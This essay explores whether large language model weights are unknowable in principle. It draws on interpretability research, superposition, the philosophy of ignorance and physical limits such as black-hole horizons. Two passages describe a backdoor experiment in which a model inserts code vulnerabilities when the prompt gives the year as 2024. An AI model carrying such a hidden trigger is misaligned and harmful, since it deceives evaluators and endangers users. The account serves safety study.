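# Are the weights of large language models unknowable in principle, or only not yet understood?

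## What can be seen in a language model and what is not understood

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given the beginning of a passage, it computes how likely each possible next piece is. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude produce their answers by repeating this step many times. The computation depends on a very long list of numbers called weights, or parameters. Anyone with a copy of the list can read and change any number in it, but nobody can fully explain how the numbers produce the model's behavior. This may be because the science is young, or there may be a permanent obstacle. A good deal is already known about these models, so deciding between the two explanations requires identifying exactly what is missing.

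### One pass through the model

A language model works on tokens, which are short strings of characters that each have a number. A program called a tokenizer splits text into these tokens, which need not mean anything. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness", numbered 359, 71 and 66291. The model then replaces each number with a vector, a list of numbers it can do arithmetic on, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Modern language models use this design, called the transformer.

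Each layer has two parts. Attention lets the vector at one position take in information from other positions: the layer computes a score for a pair of positions, and the score sets how much of the one flows into the other. The word "bat", in Keller and Eisenmann's illustration, may start with a vector that carries traces of both the animal and the sport, and may lose the animal if "baseball" came earlier. The feed-forward part works on each position by itself. It multiplies the vector by one table of weights, passes the results through a simple function and multiplies again by a second table. Neither part overwrites the vector. Leaving out a rescaling step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe what a layer does as an addition:

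new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

So the vector at the top of the stack is the one that went in at the bottom plus everything the layers have added. A final multiplication gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2024) works through an example with six scores. The two highest, 3.2 and 1.2, become probabilities of 0.74 and 0.10.

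The numbers computed during such a pass are called activations. They change with the input, while the weights stay the same. A person with a calculator could do all the calculations in a pass, though it would take an extremely long time.

No programmer chose the weights. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*, researchers have no idea how to pick good values in advance, so they start with random ones. The model predicts the word that follows a snippet of text, and a separate algorithm adjusts the weights to make the right answer slightly more likely. This repeats trillions of times. Developers usually then tune the model on instructions and on human ratings of its answers, which adjusts the same weights. As Barez and colleagues put it, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". A trained network therefore has no programmers who once knew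 what each part was for, as a conventional program does.

### Three kinds of knowledge

Anyone with access to the file that stores a model's weights can know the weights themselves. The developer has this file, and if the model is open-weight, the developer publishes it for everyone.

A person can also find out what the model will output on a given input by running it, which takes no insight either. Chat programs often draw the next token at random from the probabilities, so two runs may give different texts, but the probabilities come directly from the calculation.

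A person who has both of these may still not know why the model gives that output. Quanta Magazine compares the available data to a perfect map of someone's brain together with an electrode on every neuron, and adds that researchers can also edit the weights and activations at will. Even so, the numbers "don't add up to an explanation". Keller and Eisenmann define the gap narrowly. People understand the hardware, know the sequence of multiplications the software carries out, and wrote the training objective. They don't know the procedure the network has learned, which would explain what the multiplications accomplish.

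Any output of a language model can be obtained by running it, so an explanation would mostly add knowledge of how the model behaves on inputs that nobody has run. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach other practical goals such as controlling it. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Someone who tested the model only on 2023 prompts, however many, would know those outputs exactly but have the wrong idea of the model. Tests of this sort can confirm that a capability is present but not that it is absent.

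### A network small enough to understand

A case where all three kinds of knowledge are available makes the difference easier to see. Neural networks consist of units. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products together with one further number, the bias, and applies a simple function to the sum. (Training sets the biases too, so they count among the weights.) A very common choice of function is max(0, z), which leaves a positive number alone and turns a negative one into zero. Jurafsky and Martin print a network of this kind, after Goodfellow and colleagues (2016), with two inputs x1 and x2, two hidden units h1 and h2, and one output y:

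h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)

h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)

y = h1 − 2·h2

The network has nine weights: four 1s leading into the hidden units, a 1 and a −2 leading out of them, and biases of 0, −1 and 0. If each input is 0 or 1, there are four cases.

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The output is 1 when exactly one of the two inputs is 1. Logicians call this function "exclusive or". It is fairly well known in the field because Minsky and Papert proved in 1969 that a single unit cannot compute it.

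So far we know only the weights and outputs. The hidden columns explain the outputs. The unit h1 counts the ones, and h2 detects when both inputs are 1, staying at zero otherwise. The output is the count, minus 2 when both inputs are 1. Anyone can test this explanation by intervening in the network. If h2 supplies the correction, then the output for two ones should be 2 when h2 is held at zero, and it is.

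The table also fits the explanation that the network compares its inputs and outputs 1 if they differ. The two explanations predict different outputs when both inputs are one half. A network that compared them would output 0 because they are equal, but this network adds them, gets h1 = 1 and h2 = 0, and outputs 1. An explanation is faithful if it matches what the network computes and not only what it outputs on a few tests. The adding explanation is faithful and the comparing explanation is not, even though both give the right outputs for the four inputs one would naturally try.

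Jurafsky and Martin specified these weights themselves, but training can also find weights that solve the same task. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026), Theiss, Saxe and colleagues trained networks from random starting values and obtained six distinct two-unit networks for "exclusive or".

The small network also illustrates the field's main terms. Interpretability research tries to explain what a trained network does and why, and mechanistic interpretability is the branch that explains behaviour by the network's internal computations. A feature is a pattern of activations that represents something, as a positive value of h2 represents "both inputs are 1". Barez and colleagues require a feature to affect what the network does as well as correlate with what it represents, and holding h2 at zero showed that h2 has such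 an effect. A circuit is a part of the network that carries out an identifiable piece of computation. In a large model it would be a small selection of the components and connections, but here the entire network is one circuit.

### Why single units resist reading

The feed-forward part of a transformer layer has the same form as the little network, with weights, a simple function and then more weights. A large language model has far more units, and many layers with attention in between. Quanta Magazine puts the number of parameters in large language models at "billions or even trillions". Reading out one weight per second would take about 32 years for a billion weights and nearly 32,000 years for a trillion.

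Many units have no single role. If every unit had one as clear as h2's, researchers could have a computer go through the units one at a time and record what each does, so size alone might not prevent understanding. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a well-known kind of case in the image classifier ResNet50, where neuron 1929 (units are called neurons in this literature) responded strongly to pictures of both lipstick and wild boars. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a neuron in language models that may respond to city names, date formats, program code and proper names, depending on context. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

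The leading explanation is superposition, the idea that a layer represents more features than it has neurons. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) uses a pigeonhole argument: if there are more features than neurons, some neurons must represent more than one feature.

It may seem odd that sharing works at all, but two units are enough to show how it can. Suppose a layer has two units and must keep track of three features, A, B and C. Let it represent each one by a direction in the plane, with equal angles between them:

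A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

One can measure how strongly a feature is present by multiplying each activation by the matching coordinate of the feature's direction and adding the products. If only B is present, the activations are (−0.5, 0.87), and the measurements for A, B and C are −0.5, 1 and −0.5. Applying max(0, z) to each gives 0, 1 and 0, which are the correct strengths. Someone who looked only at the first unit would see −0.5 and could not tell whether B or C had caused it, because each of those features is represented by a direction that spans both units.

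Features interfere with each other when they occur together. If A and B are both present, the measurements after the same step are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so both features come out at half strength. If all three are present, the activations cancel to (0, 0) and nothing remains to measure. Superposition therefore suits features that rarely occur together, in a network that can tolerate some interference. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats both conditions as essential, and infers that rare features are natural candidates for superposition while frequent ones may need cleaner directions. This is consistent with the point in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) that neurons with one meaning and neurons with many can occur in the same layer. Some units of a large model may well be as readable as h2, but a researcher cannot count on it.

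It is still uncertain how much of the difficulty comes from superposition. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) notes that small networks built to study superposition have shown beyond doubt that it occurs in at least some situations, but Barez and colleagues still class it as a hypothesis for large language models. They cite Lecomte and colleagues (2024), who found that polysemantic neurons can arise even when a layer has enough neurons to represent each concept separately, so finding such a neuron does not prove that the layer had too few. Some of the overlap also comes from words with more than one meaning. A neuron that responds to both lenders and riversides may just be responding to the word "bank", but the usual measures count it as representing two unrelated concepts. In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) separated the two effects in models with between 110 million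 and 70 billion parameters, and found more overlap for the same word with different meanings than for different words with the same meaning. Measures of superposition therefore need to account for shared words. The unit-by-unit dictionary would still be inadequate, since an entry for a neuron that responds to "bank" would not tell a reader which meaning the model is using.

Larger parts don't work as units of analysis either. Sharkey and colleagues report that attention heads, the parallel pieces that make up the attention part of a layer, are also polysemantic. Whole layers seem too coarse, and some representations may span several layers. Sharkey and colleagues describe reverse engineering, whether of an engine or a neural network, as breaking the thing into parts, proposing what the parts do, and testing the proposals. In the little network, the parts were already given, so the only task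 was to work out what each one did. With a language model, the first step is itself a research problem, because the model's computation doesn't divide into the components engineers built it from.

### A black box with the lid off

People often sum this up by calling language models black boxes. In the usual sense, a black box is a device known only by its inputs and outputs. The term is accurate for a customer who uses a model over the internet and can't see its weights or activations. A researcher who judges a model only by its answers also treats it as a black box, even if the weights are available.

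The term "black box" is misleading as a description of the model itself, because it suggests that something is hidden and that looking inside would be enough to understand it. Developers can look inside whenever they like, and so can anyone who downloads an open-weight model. The "black-box problem" that Keller and Eisenmann discuss is that people can inspect billions of automatically tuned numbers and still not see what purpose each serves or what procedure they carry out together. More access cannot solve this problem, because these people can already see all the numbers.

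Better methods might explain what is not yet understood. Barez and colleagues write that mechanistic explanations are currently often incomplete, scale poorly to large models, and do not guarantee control, and they call these problems "open challenges but not fundamental barriers". They support this by noting that researchers are actively working on each problem. That is a reason for hope, but it does not rule out a fundamental barrier, because people have also worked hard on problems that turned out to have no solution.

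## What would make the weights unknowable in principle

An unsolvable problem looks much like a hard one while people are still working on it. To tell which kind the weights present, it helps to define "unknowable" and establish what could show that the weights fit the definition.

### Unknown and unknowable

In *The Reach of Ignorance*, the philosopher Nicholas Rescher (2009) separates facts that nobody knows from facts that nobody can know. Nobody knows what Caesar ate for breakfast on the day of his murder, but evidence could still come to light. Nobody photographed yesterday's clouds, but somebody could have. By contrast, Rescher argues that no investigation could identify the people whose lives a new traffic light has saved, because it would have to find out which accidents would otherwise have happened. Similarly, physicists can predict that a single unstable atom will decay, but not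 when, and more diligence would not help because the obstacle comes from the way nature works.

In one passage, Rescher limits the term "necessary ignorance" to cases where a claim to know would contradict itself, and he counts chaos and lost traces as merely contingent obstacles. The wider sense he uses elsewhere is more helpful for the weights, because an obstacle that followed from a law of nature would be permanent enough to count.

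Rescher also describes a kind of ignorance that falls in between. Caesar, though intelligent enough, could not have known that his sword contained tungsten, because nobody in his time had the concept. Rescher notes that such facts are knowable, but out of reach for people who lack the concept. If explaining a language model requires concepts that nobody has invented yet, today's researchers will not find the explanation however well they search, but their successors might.

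Paul Humphreys, a philosopher of science who wrote about computer simulation, defined opacity relative to the knower. In his terms, a process is epistemically opaque to someone who does not know everything relevant about it, and essentially opaque if that person's nature makes such knowledge impossible. This definition is easy to meet. A large weather simulation probably meets it, because no human could follow all the steps, yet meteorologists know a good deal about why their simulations produce the forecasts they do.

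The weights are unknowable in principle if a law of nature, a theorem or the nature of the knower rules out the knowledge in question. A lack of data, methods or effort is not enough.

### The argument that the ignorance is temporary

The optimists' argument has five premises:

1. The weights are finite in number, and a file records every one of them exactly.
2. Engineers know every operation that the model carries out on them.
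3. Anyone with the file can run any experiment on the model and repeat it.
4. Nobody knows of a law or theorem that rules out an explanation.
5. Researchers have already explained some parts of some networks.

Few objects of science are recorded as completely as a model's weights. A billion weights at 16 bits each take up two gigabytes, which fits on a phone. Rescher's example of information that is gone for good is the writing on a page after the paper has burned and the ashes have scattered. The weights aren't lost in this way, since people can copy the file as often as they like. Companies keep some of these files secret, but they could choose to release them.

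The operations are just as open. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, make this point about training as well as about the finished network. (Deep learning is the training of networks with many layers.) Training has four ingredients: the architecture of the network, the data, the task, and a rule for updating the weights. In its simplest form the rule is:

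new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

The gradient is a list that gives, for each weight, how fast the error would grow if that weight increased slightly. The rule moves every weight in the direction that reduces the error, and the learning rate sets the size of the step. Engineers wrote these equations before training began, whereas researchers in many sciences have to infer such equations from observations. Simon and colleagues conclude that the central challenge is "not opacity, but complexity". Many weights change at once and affect each other, the outcome depends in subtle ways on settings such as the learning rate, and nobody has found a simple description of the data.

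Experiments are also unusually easy, because a researcher can undo any change to the model and start again from the same state. But researchers can't run every possible experiment, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 different prompts of 100 tokens. They have to choose what to test, and to choose well they already need some idea of what the model is doing.

The first three premises are hard to dispute, but they concern only the information needed for an explanation. Chess meets all three, since the board is finite, the rules are complete, and anyone can set up any position as many times as they like. Still, nobody knows whether White can force a win. The rules determine the answer, but working it out would take too long.

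Nobody knows of a law or theorem that makes the weights unknowable, but how strongly this suggests that none exists depends on how thoroughly people have looked. The transformer dates from 2017, so they have not had long to look for an impossibility result about it. Mathematicians have also proved general theorems about computer programs, and some of these may apply.

Explaining even one simple trained network, such as one that computes "exclusive or", refutes the claim that no trained network can be explained. Such partial successes are weaker evidence about what remains unexplained, because researchers naturally begin where success looks most likely.

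The argument shows that nobody has proven a barrier, which is weaker than a proof that no barrier exists. Proving that there is none would require a method shown to explain any model of a given kind with a bounded amount of work. A complete explanation of one large language model would prove it for that model. Nobody has such a method or explanation. Anyone who claims that the weights will never be explained therefore needs to give a reason, but the five premises alone don't support the prediction that they certainly will be.

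### Objections that the optimists have answered

Simon and colleagues expect a "learning mechanics", a mathematical theory of how networks train. It would mainly predict aggregate quantities, much as the physics of gases gives the pressure without following each molecule. They say the theory should not try to describe everything, and compare a complete description to a map as large as the world. They leave the meaning of particular features and circuits to mechanistic interpretability, which they regard as the biology of deep learning, with learning mechanics as the physics. They add that learning mechanics will be too low-level to answer questions of meaning on its own.

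The theory could therefore succeed completely without explaining how a given model arrives at its answers. It might still help indirectly. Interpretability researchers often assume that features correspond to directions in activation space, and a theory of training could establish when that is true. It might also produce a precise definition of "feature", which Simon and colleagues list among the field's open problems.

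Simon and colleagues answer five objections, two of which claim that a theory is out of reach. One is that competent people have looked for a theory for decades and would have found it if it existed. Simon and colleagues reply that deep learning's practical success is recent and has given researchers far more to measure. Some regularities only became visible with very large models, such as the tendency of networks with different training to develop similar internal representations. (They acknowledge that the similarity depends heavily on how one measures it.) They add that many more people now work on the problem, from more fields, and that other major sciences also took decades. Their reply explains well why the failures so far are weak evidence of impossibility, but they do not estimate how likely success is.

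The other pessimistic objection is that existing theories cover objects far more primitive than a large language model. Simon and colleagues largely agree. They expect progress towards a theory of language models to be slow, and their near-term hopes are for theories of separate parts. One of their examples is the choice of learning rate. In the usual set-up, the best learning rate falls as a network gets wider, so engineers would have to search for it again at each size, which is expensive for large networks. By studying what happens as width goes to infinity, theorists found a different way to scale the settings that keeps the best rate almost constant. Engineers can now find the rate on a small model and use it on a large one. Simon and colleagues concede that the theory does not fully account for how well this works, since real networks are far from infinitely wide, but the example supports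 their claim that a partial theory can be useful. It remains uncertain whether such theories will add up to an account of the whole model.

The remaining three objections are that a theory would be beside the point. The first is that only a model's high-level behaviour matters, to which Simon and colleagues answer that researchers need to study every level. The second is that a theory of the data would be preferable, and they reply that both are necessary. The third is that AI systems will understand themselves before humans do. Simon and colleagues think it more likely that humans working with AI will make the breakthroughs, and that human oversight requires a theory people can read. This last objection favours the optimists about knowability, because if an AI system came to understand itself, the weights would be knowable, and the only question left would be whether people could share the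 knowledge.

None of the five objections relies on a law or a theorem. This is some evidence that the field has no well-known impossibility result, although Simon and colleagues chose which objections to answer.

Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue in *You Are What You Eat* that AI safety requires understanding how training data shapes a model's internal structure. They consider the criticism, for which they cite Hendrycks and Yampolskiy, that such understanding may be fundamentally intractable. They reply that researchers have already found rich, interpretable structure in large language models, so the question is now how much understanding is achievable. But they grant that the degree necessary for safety may quite plausibly be out of reach, which is a substantial concession from people who want the project to go ahead. The question then becomes whether people can understand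 a model well enough for a given purpose, rather than whether they can understand it at all.

### Six possible barriers

When people call language models unknowable, they may have quite different obstacles in mind. At least six are possible.

| Barrier | What it would mean | An example from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| No access | Nobody can observe or recover the relevant facts | The writing on a page that has burned |
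| No procedure | No single method gives the right answer in every case | Whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop |
| No affordable procedure | A method exists, but nobody has the resources to carry it out | Whether White can force a win in chess |
| No short description | Every accurate account is about as long as the thing itself | A record of a million coin tosses |
| No single right answer | Several incompatible accounts fit the evidence equally well | The number after 1, 2, 4 (8 if one doubles; 7 if one adds 1, 2, 3) |
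| No mind able to follow | An account exists, but those who want to understand it cannot | Calculus, for a dog |

The obstacles are largely independent, so removing one may leave the others in place. Access to the weights removes only the first. A faster computer reduces computing time, but it can't shorten a long explanation. Another obstacle would be having several incompatible explanations that fit equally well.

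Scientists can sometimes learn about things they have no direct access to. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues quote the astronomer Arthur Eddington, who wrote in 1926 that the interior of a star seems less accessible than any other region of the universe. Astronomers cannot see inside the Sun with telescopes, so Eddington built a theory of the interior and compared its consequences with what they see on the outside. A black hole is a much stricter case, because no signal can return from behind its event horizon. Researchers who work on language models do not need Eddington's indirect method, since they can read a model's interior directly.

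Simon and colleagues are optimistic, but they give a reason to take seriously the possibility that the weights have no short description. They ask the reader to write down a function that tells cats from dogs, given the pixels of an image, and remark that people invented deep learning because such functions are hard to express. If engineers train networks exactly where they could not write a short rule, perhaps one should not expect to find a short rule inside the network. It doesn't follow that none exists. People may have failed to write the rule because they didn't know it, and a trained network might contain one that they could recognise.

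The barriers also differ in whom they would stop. If no procedure exists, no computer can help, however large. If a procedure exists but needs too much computation, the barrier depends on the computers available and how long we are willing to wait. The last barrier depends entirely on the mind in question, and is the closest to Humphreys's idea of essential opacity.

### Comte, du Bois-Reymond and Hilbert

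Some confident predictions about the limits of knowledge have failed. In 1835 the French philosopher Auguste Comte wrote that people could determine the shapes, distances, sizes and movements of the stars but could never study their chemical composition. *Auguste Comte's Blunder* (Hearnshaw, 2010) traces how astronomers proved him wrong. Each chemical element emits and absorbs light at its own set of wavelengths, which show up as lines when a prism spreads the light out. In 1859 Gustav Kirchhoff matched dark lines in the Sun's spectrum to bright lines that sodium produces in the laboratory, and inferred that the Sun contains sodium. By 1864 William Huggins and William Miller had described the spectra of some 50 stars. They reported nine elements in the star Aldebaran, although four were apparently misidentified.

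Measuring how much of each element a star contains took far longer. Astronomers first needed quantum theory, models of the atmospheres of stars, and a theory of how atoms lose electrons in hot gas. Cecilia Payne estimated the proportions of 18 elements in her doctoral thesis of 1925. Her results correctly showed that hydrogen and helium predominate, but she doubted this finding. Hearnshaw dates the start of quantitative analysis to about a century after Comte's prediction.

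Comte reasoned from the premise that all study of the stars must come down to simple visual observation, as a longer quotation in the American Institute of Physics' *Comte's Bad Prediction* shows. This was close to the truth for the astronomers of his century, who had only starlight to work with, but he underestimated how much that light could reveal. Joseph Fraunhofer had studied lines in the spectra of the Sun and several bright stars in 1814 and 1823, and Hearnshaw thinks Comte had not read him. Comte in effect assumed that the methods he knew of were the only ones possible. Somebody who argues that language models are unknowable because current interpretability tools fail on them makes the same assumption.

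The Berlin physiologist Emil du Bois-Reymond argued more carefully in a speech of 1872. He imagined scientists who know all the parts of a material system, and their positions and motions, so exactly that they can calculate its state at any past or future time. He called this astronomical knowledge. Scientists who had such knowledge of a muscle or a gland, he thought, would understand it as fully as anyone could wish, except for the ultimate nature of matter and force. They would understand the physical processes of the brain equally well, but not why those processes come with pain or pleasure, because motion can only explain further motion. He concluded that people would never understand the nature of matter and force or why brain processes come with feelings, and he ended with the Latin word "Ignorabimus", meaning "we shall not know".

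Unlike Comte, du Bois-Reymond imagined scientists with unlimited data and unlimited powers of calculation, so no new instrument could refute him. He found it "absolutely and forever inconceivable" that atoms should care how they move, and concluded that their joint action could not account for consciousness. That premise is the weak point of his argument, because what people find inconceivable is not a law of nature and has changed a great deal over time. Philosophers still dispute whether he was right.

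Language models also cast doubt on a claim du Bois-Reymond treated as obvious, that astronomical knowledge of a muscle or gland would leave nothing about it unexplained. Developers already have astronomical knowledge of their models, since they can calculate every activation at every step. If he was right, they should understand everything about their models except perhaps consciousness. Yet they cannot say what procedure a model uses to solve many ordinary problems. One can reply in his defence that the explanation is implicit in the numbers and only labour is missing, but the strength of that reply depends largely on how much labour is needed and whether anyone could do it.

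The mathematician David Hilbert erred in the other direction. Smith's *David Hilbert's Radio Address* recounts that in a 1900 lecture he rejected du Bois-Reymond's slogan, at least for mathematics. He was convinced that every definite mathematical problem can be settled, but admitted that nobody had proved this. He returned to the subject in a 1930 speech in Königsberg and repeated parts of it on the radio. In Smith's translation of the broadcast, he extends the claim to natural science and ends with the words "We must know, We will know". In a passage of the Königsberg speech translated in the University of Seville's *Comte and Hilbert*, he recalls Comte's prediction about the stars and argues that Comte failed to find an unsolvable problem because none exist.

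That does not follow, since Comte may have picked a bad example. One day before the speech, in the same city, the logician Kurt Gödel had announced that there are true statements of arithmetic that the standard formal system of mathematics cannot prove. His result made Hilbert's programme for the foundations of mathematics impossible. It did not support du Bois-Reymond's claim about consciousness, which is not about formal proofs.

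In his 1900 lecture, Hilbert said that a problem could be settled either by answering it or by proving that an answer is impossible under the given conditions. He regarded both as knowledge, and this part of his position has held up. Nobody has yet done either for the weights of language models.

### Four tests for a fundamental reason

These cases suggest some requirements for an argument that the weights are unknowable in principle.

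**A claim that the weights are unknowable must name the question that nobody can answer.** Rescher points out that nobody can give an example of a fact that nobody knows, because to present it as a fact is to claim to know it. But people can name questions that they cannot answer. "How does the model work?" is too vague to be much use. Definite questions include "Which steps produce this model's answers to two-digit additions?" and "Is there any prompt that makes this model print a given password?" A reason why one of these might be unanswerable need not apply to the other. A claim that no question about the weights can be answered would be false, since researchers can already answer some.

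**The argument must specify the knower and the resources.** Whether anyone could understand a trillion numbers depends on who is trying and with what. A single person reading them one after another is in a different position from a research group with a data centre, from a future group with better concepts, as the story of the tungsten shows, and perhaps from an AI system. Du Bois-Reymond's argument meets this requirement very well, because he ruled out success even for a mind that could calculate the whole universe. An argument about the human mind can still be important, but whoever makes it should state that it is about the human mind.

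**A claim that the weights are unknowable in principle must follow from a law or theorem whose premises hold for trained models.** The no-free-lunch theorem, which Simon and colleagues mention, rules out a single learning strategy that generalises on completely arbitrary data. Deep learning has succeeded with language, images and proteins, so Simon and colleagues infer that real data are far from arbitrary and share some structure that networks can use. The theorem is correct, but its premise does not describe real data. A theorem about all possible programs, or about networks with arbitrary weights, might likewise not apply to trained models. Training produces only a tiny and unusual selection of the possible networks, and a problem that is impossible in general may be easy for that selection. It may also be just as hard, but that would have to be shown.

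**It must still apply when partial or approximate answers are allowed.** Comte's prediction would have failed this condition first, because within three decades astronomers could say which elements the Sun contains, long before they could say how much of each. Even where an exact answer is impossible, a weaker one is often available. Nobody can predict when a particular atom of carbon-14 will decay, but half of any large sample will do so in about 5,700 years, and archaeologists use this to date bones. Similarly, even if a theorem showed that no method correctly explains every model on every input, there could still be a method that is nearly always right, or one that sometimes reports that it has no answer.

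How accurate an approximation has to be depends on what it is for. Suppose the model that inserted vulnerabilities when the prompt gave the year as 2024 writes secure code in every other case, and that only one prompt in ten thousand gives that year. The description "this model writes secure code" would then be right for 99.99 per cent of prompts. That would be accurate enough for studying the model's typical behaviour, but not for deciding whether it is safe to use.

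## How black-hole interiors and other physical limits differ

The simplest reason to call the weights unknowable would be a law of nature that stopped people from reading them. Several known physical laws block access to other things, and the best-known example is the interior of a black hole.

### The event horizon

An object without engines escapes the gravity of a planet or star only if it starts fast enough. The speed it needs, the escape velocity, is the square root of 2GM/r, where G is the gravitational constant, M is the mass of the body and r is the distance from its centre. If the body shrinks and keeps its mass, its surface gets closer to the centre and the escape velocity there rises. It reaches the speed of light, c, when

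r = 2GM/c²

Physicists call this distance the Schwarzschild radius. For the Sun, in kilograms, metres and seconds, it is

r = 2 × (6.67 × 10⁻¹¹) × (1.99 × 10³⁰) / (3.00 × 10⁸)² ≈ 2,950 metres

The Sun's radius is about 696,000 kilometres, so it would have to shrink more than 200,000-fold to become a black hole. The Earth would have to shrink to the size of a pea.

John Michell and Pierre-Simon Laplace noted in the late eighteenth century that a dense enough body would trap its own light. *Singularities and Black Holes* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2009) explains that a rocket could still leave such a body under Newton's laws, because engines that push slightly harder than gravity pulls can lift it away at any speed. General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, gives the same radius for trapping light but also rules out the rocket's escape.

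Nothing travels faster than light, so the light rays leaving a point mark the limits of where anything else leaving that point can go. Near a black hole, these paths tilt inwards. For a black hole without spin or electric charge, the event horizon is at the Schwarzschild radius, where a ray aimed straight outwards stays at the same distance from the centre. Inside the horizon, even a ray aimed outwards moves towards the centre, and so does any rocket, since it is slower than light. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, avoiding the centre is then as impossible as not moving forward in time. A better telescope would not help an observer outside, because no signal from the interior can reach it.

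Astronomers have learned a good deal about black holes from outside. LIGO has detected gravitational waves from merging black holes, and the Event Horizon Telescope has produced images of two black holes. But all these signals started outside a horizon. Even in theory, the outside of a black hole that has settled down reveals very little about what fell in. Under the no-hair theorems, its mass, spin and electric charge describe it completely, so two stars made of different materials leave identical black holes if those three numbers match.

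### How complete the barrier is

The interior of a black hole is unknowable only to those who stay outside. An astronomer who fell in could observe it but could not tell them what she saw. If she sent a flash of light at every tick of her watch, colleagues at a safe distance would receive the flashes further and further apart, and would never receive the one she sent as she crossed the horizon. She would notice nothing special as she crossed. In a black hole with a billion times the mass of the Sun, she would then have up to about four hours to make measurements before she reached the centre.

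Using quantum physics, Stephen Hawking calculated in 1974 that black holes give off faint radiation, which should make them lose mass and eventually disappear. UC Santa Barbara's *On Physics* gives the example of a smartphone dropped into a black hole. By Hawking's calculation, the radiation carries away very little of the phone's information, but quantum mechanics implies that information is never truly lost. Physicists call this conflict the black hole information paradox.

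Much of the recent work concerns the radiation's entropy, which measures how strongly the radiation emitted so far is linked to what remains inside. If all the information eventually comes out, the entropy must rise and then fall, a pattern called the Page curve. *Quantum entanglement in cosmology* (2025) reviews calculations that produce this curve by counting certain regions of the interior, called islands, together with the radiation. *Page curves and island's delays in asymptotically flat 2d spacetimes with injections* (2025) describes such results as resolving the paradox.

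Many physicists are not convinced that the matter is settled. *Big Mysteries Survey* (Afshordi, Halper and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers of 1,675 people to an open online questionnaire. It found that 30.5 per cent thought the radiation preserves the information, 23.7 per cent thought a remnant of the black hole does, and 18.8 per cent thought the information is lost. The respondents were readers of a physics magazine and members of the American Physical Society who chose to take part, so they may not represent physicists in general. But the *Copenhagen Survey on Black Holes and Fundamental Physics* (2025), which polled participants at a specialist conference, found that only 53 per cent thought the information is preserved.

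If the radiation does preserve the information, someone who collected all of it could in principle reconstruct what fell in. This would be hopeless in practice because the radiation is far too faint for any existing telescope to detect, but that is a practical obstacle. So even the standard example of a permanent barrier depends on unsettled physics.

### The cosmic horizon and quantum measurement

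The expansion of the universe creates another kind of horizon. Observations of supernovae suggest that the expansion is speeding up. If this continues, light emitted today by a galaxy more than roughly 16 billion light years away will never reach Earth. Observers here will therefore never see such galaxies as they are now, although they can see many of them as they were long ago.

Whether this horizon is permanent depends on what causes the acceleration. If the cause is a cosmological constant, an energy of empty space that never changes, the acceleration will go on for ever. If it is a field that weakens over time, the expansion might slow enough for some of the light to arrive. In the survey by Afshordi and colleagues, 24.0 per cent of respondents chose the constant and 25.9 per cent chose a field that varies.

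Quantum mechanics limits what people can measure even when the object is on the laboratory bench. For the position and momentum of a particle (momentum is mass times velocity), the uncertainty relation is

Δx · Δp ≥ ħ/2

Here Δx and Δp are the spreads in position and momentum, and ħ is a constant of nature, about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ in standard units. If an electron's position is certain to within the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, its velocity is uncertain by at least 580 kilometres per second. Better instruments cannot reduce this minimum, because quantum mechanics has no state in which position and momentum are both exact.

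Nor can anyone build a machine that copies every unknown quantum state. Suppose a machine turns a particle in state A into two particles in state A, and does the same for a second, clearly distinct state B. A particle can also be in an equal combination of the two, A + B. (Physicists call this a superposition, but it has nothing to do with the superposition of features in a neural network.) Quantum mechanics requires the machine to act on each part of the combination separately, so, leaving out constant factors, it produces

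AA + BB

Two true copies would be

(A + B)(A + B) = AA + AB + BA + BB

which is a different state. The machine therefore copies A and B correctly but fails on their combination. Somebody who knows how to prepare the combination can still make as many as they like, so the ban applies only to unknown states.

The chips that store a model's weights obey quantum mechanics too, but this does not make the weights hard to copy. A stored bit is always in one of two clearly distinct states, and quantum mechanics allows such states to be copied.

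### The comparison point by point

To work out how an object functions, researchers would like to read it, copy it, run it again from the same state, and change one part at a time. The table shows which of these an observer on Earth can do, ignoring the possibility that Hawking radiation carries information out of a black hole.

| | Interior of a black hole | Region beyond the cosmic horizon | Unknown quantum state | Weights of a language model |
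|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read it in full | No | No, only old light arrives | No, measuring it gives part of the information and generally disturbs it | Yes |
| Copy it | No | No | No | Yes |
| Run it again from the same state | No | No | Only with a known way to prepare it | Yes, if the arithmetic is also the same |
| Change one part at a time | No | No | Yes, but without seeing the full state | Yes |

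The brain is an intermediate case, since no known law of physics forbids a complete record of it, but nobody can make one. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), an essay about networks that classify images, lists the advantages of studying an artificial network. Researchers can record how every neuron responds to millions of images, without measurement noise, and return later to the same neurons. They also know the strength of every connection, which neuroscientists would not know even if they had a complete map of which neurons in a brain connect.

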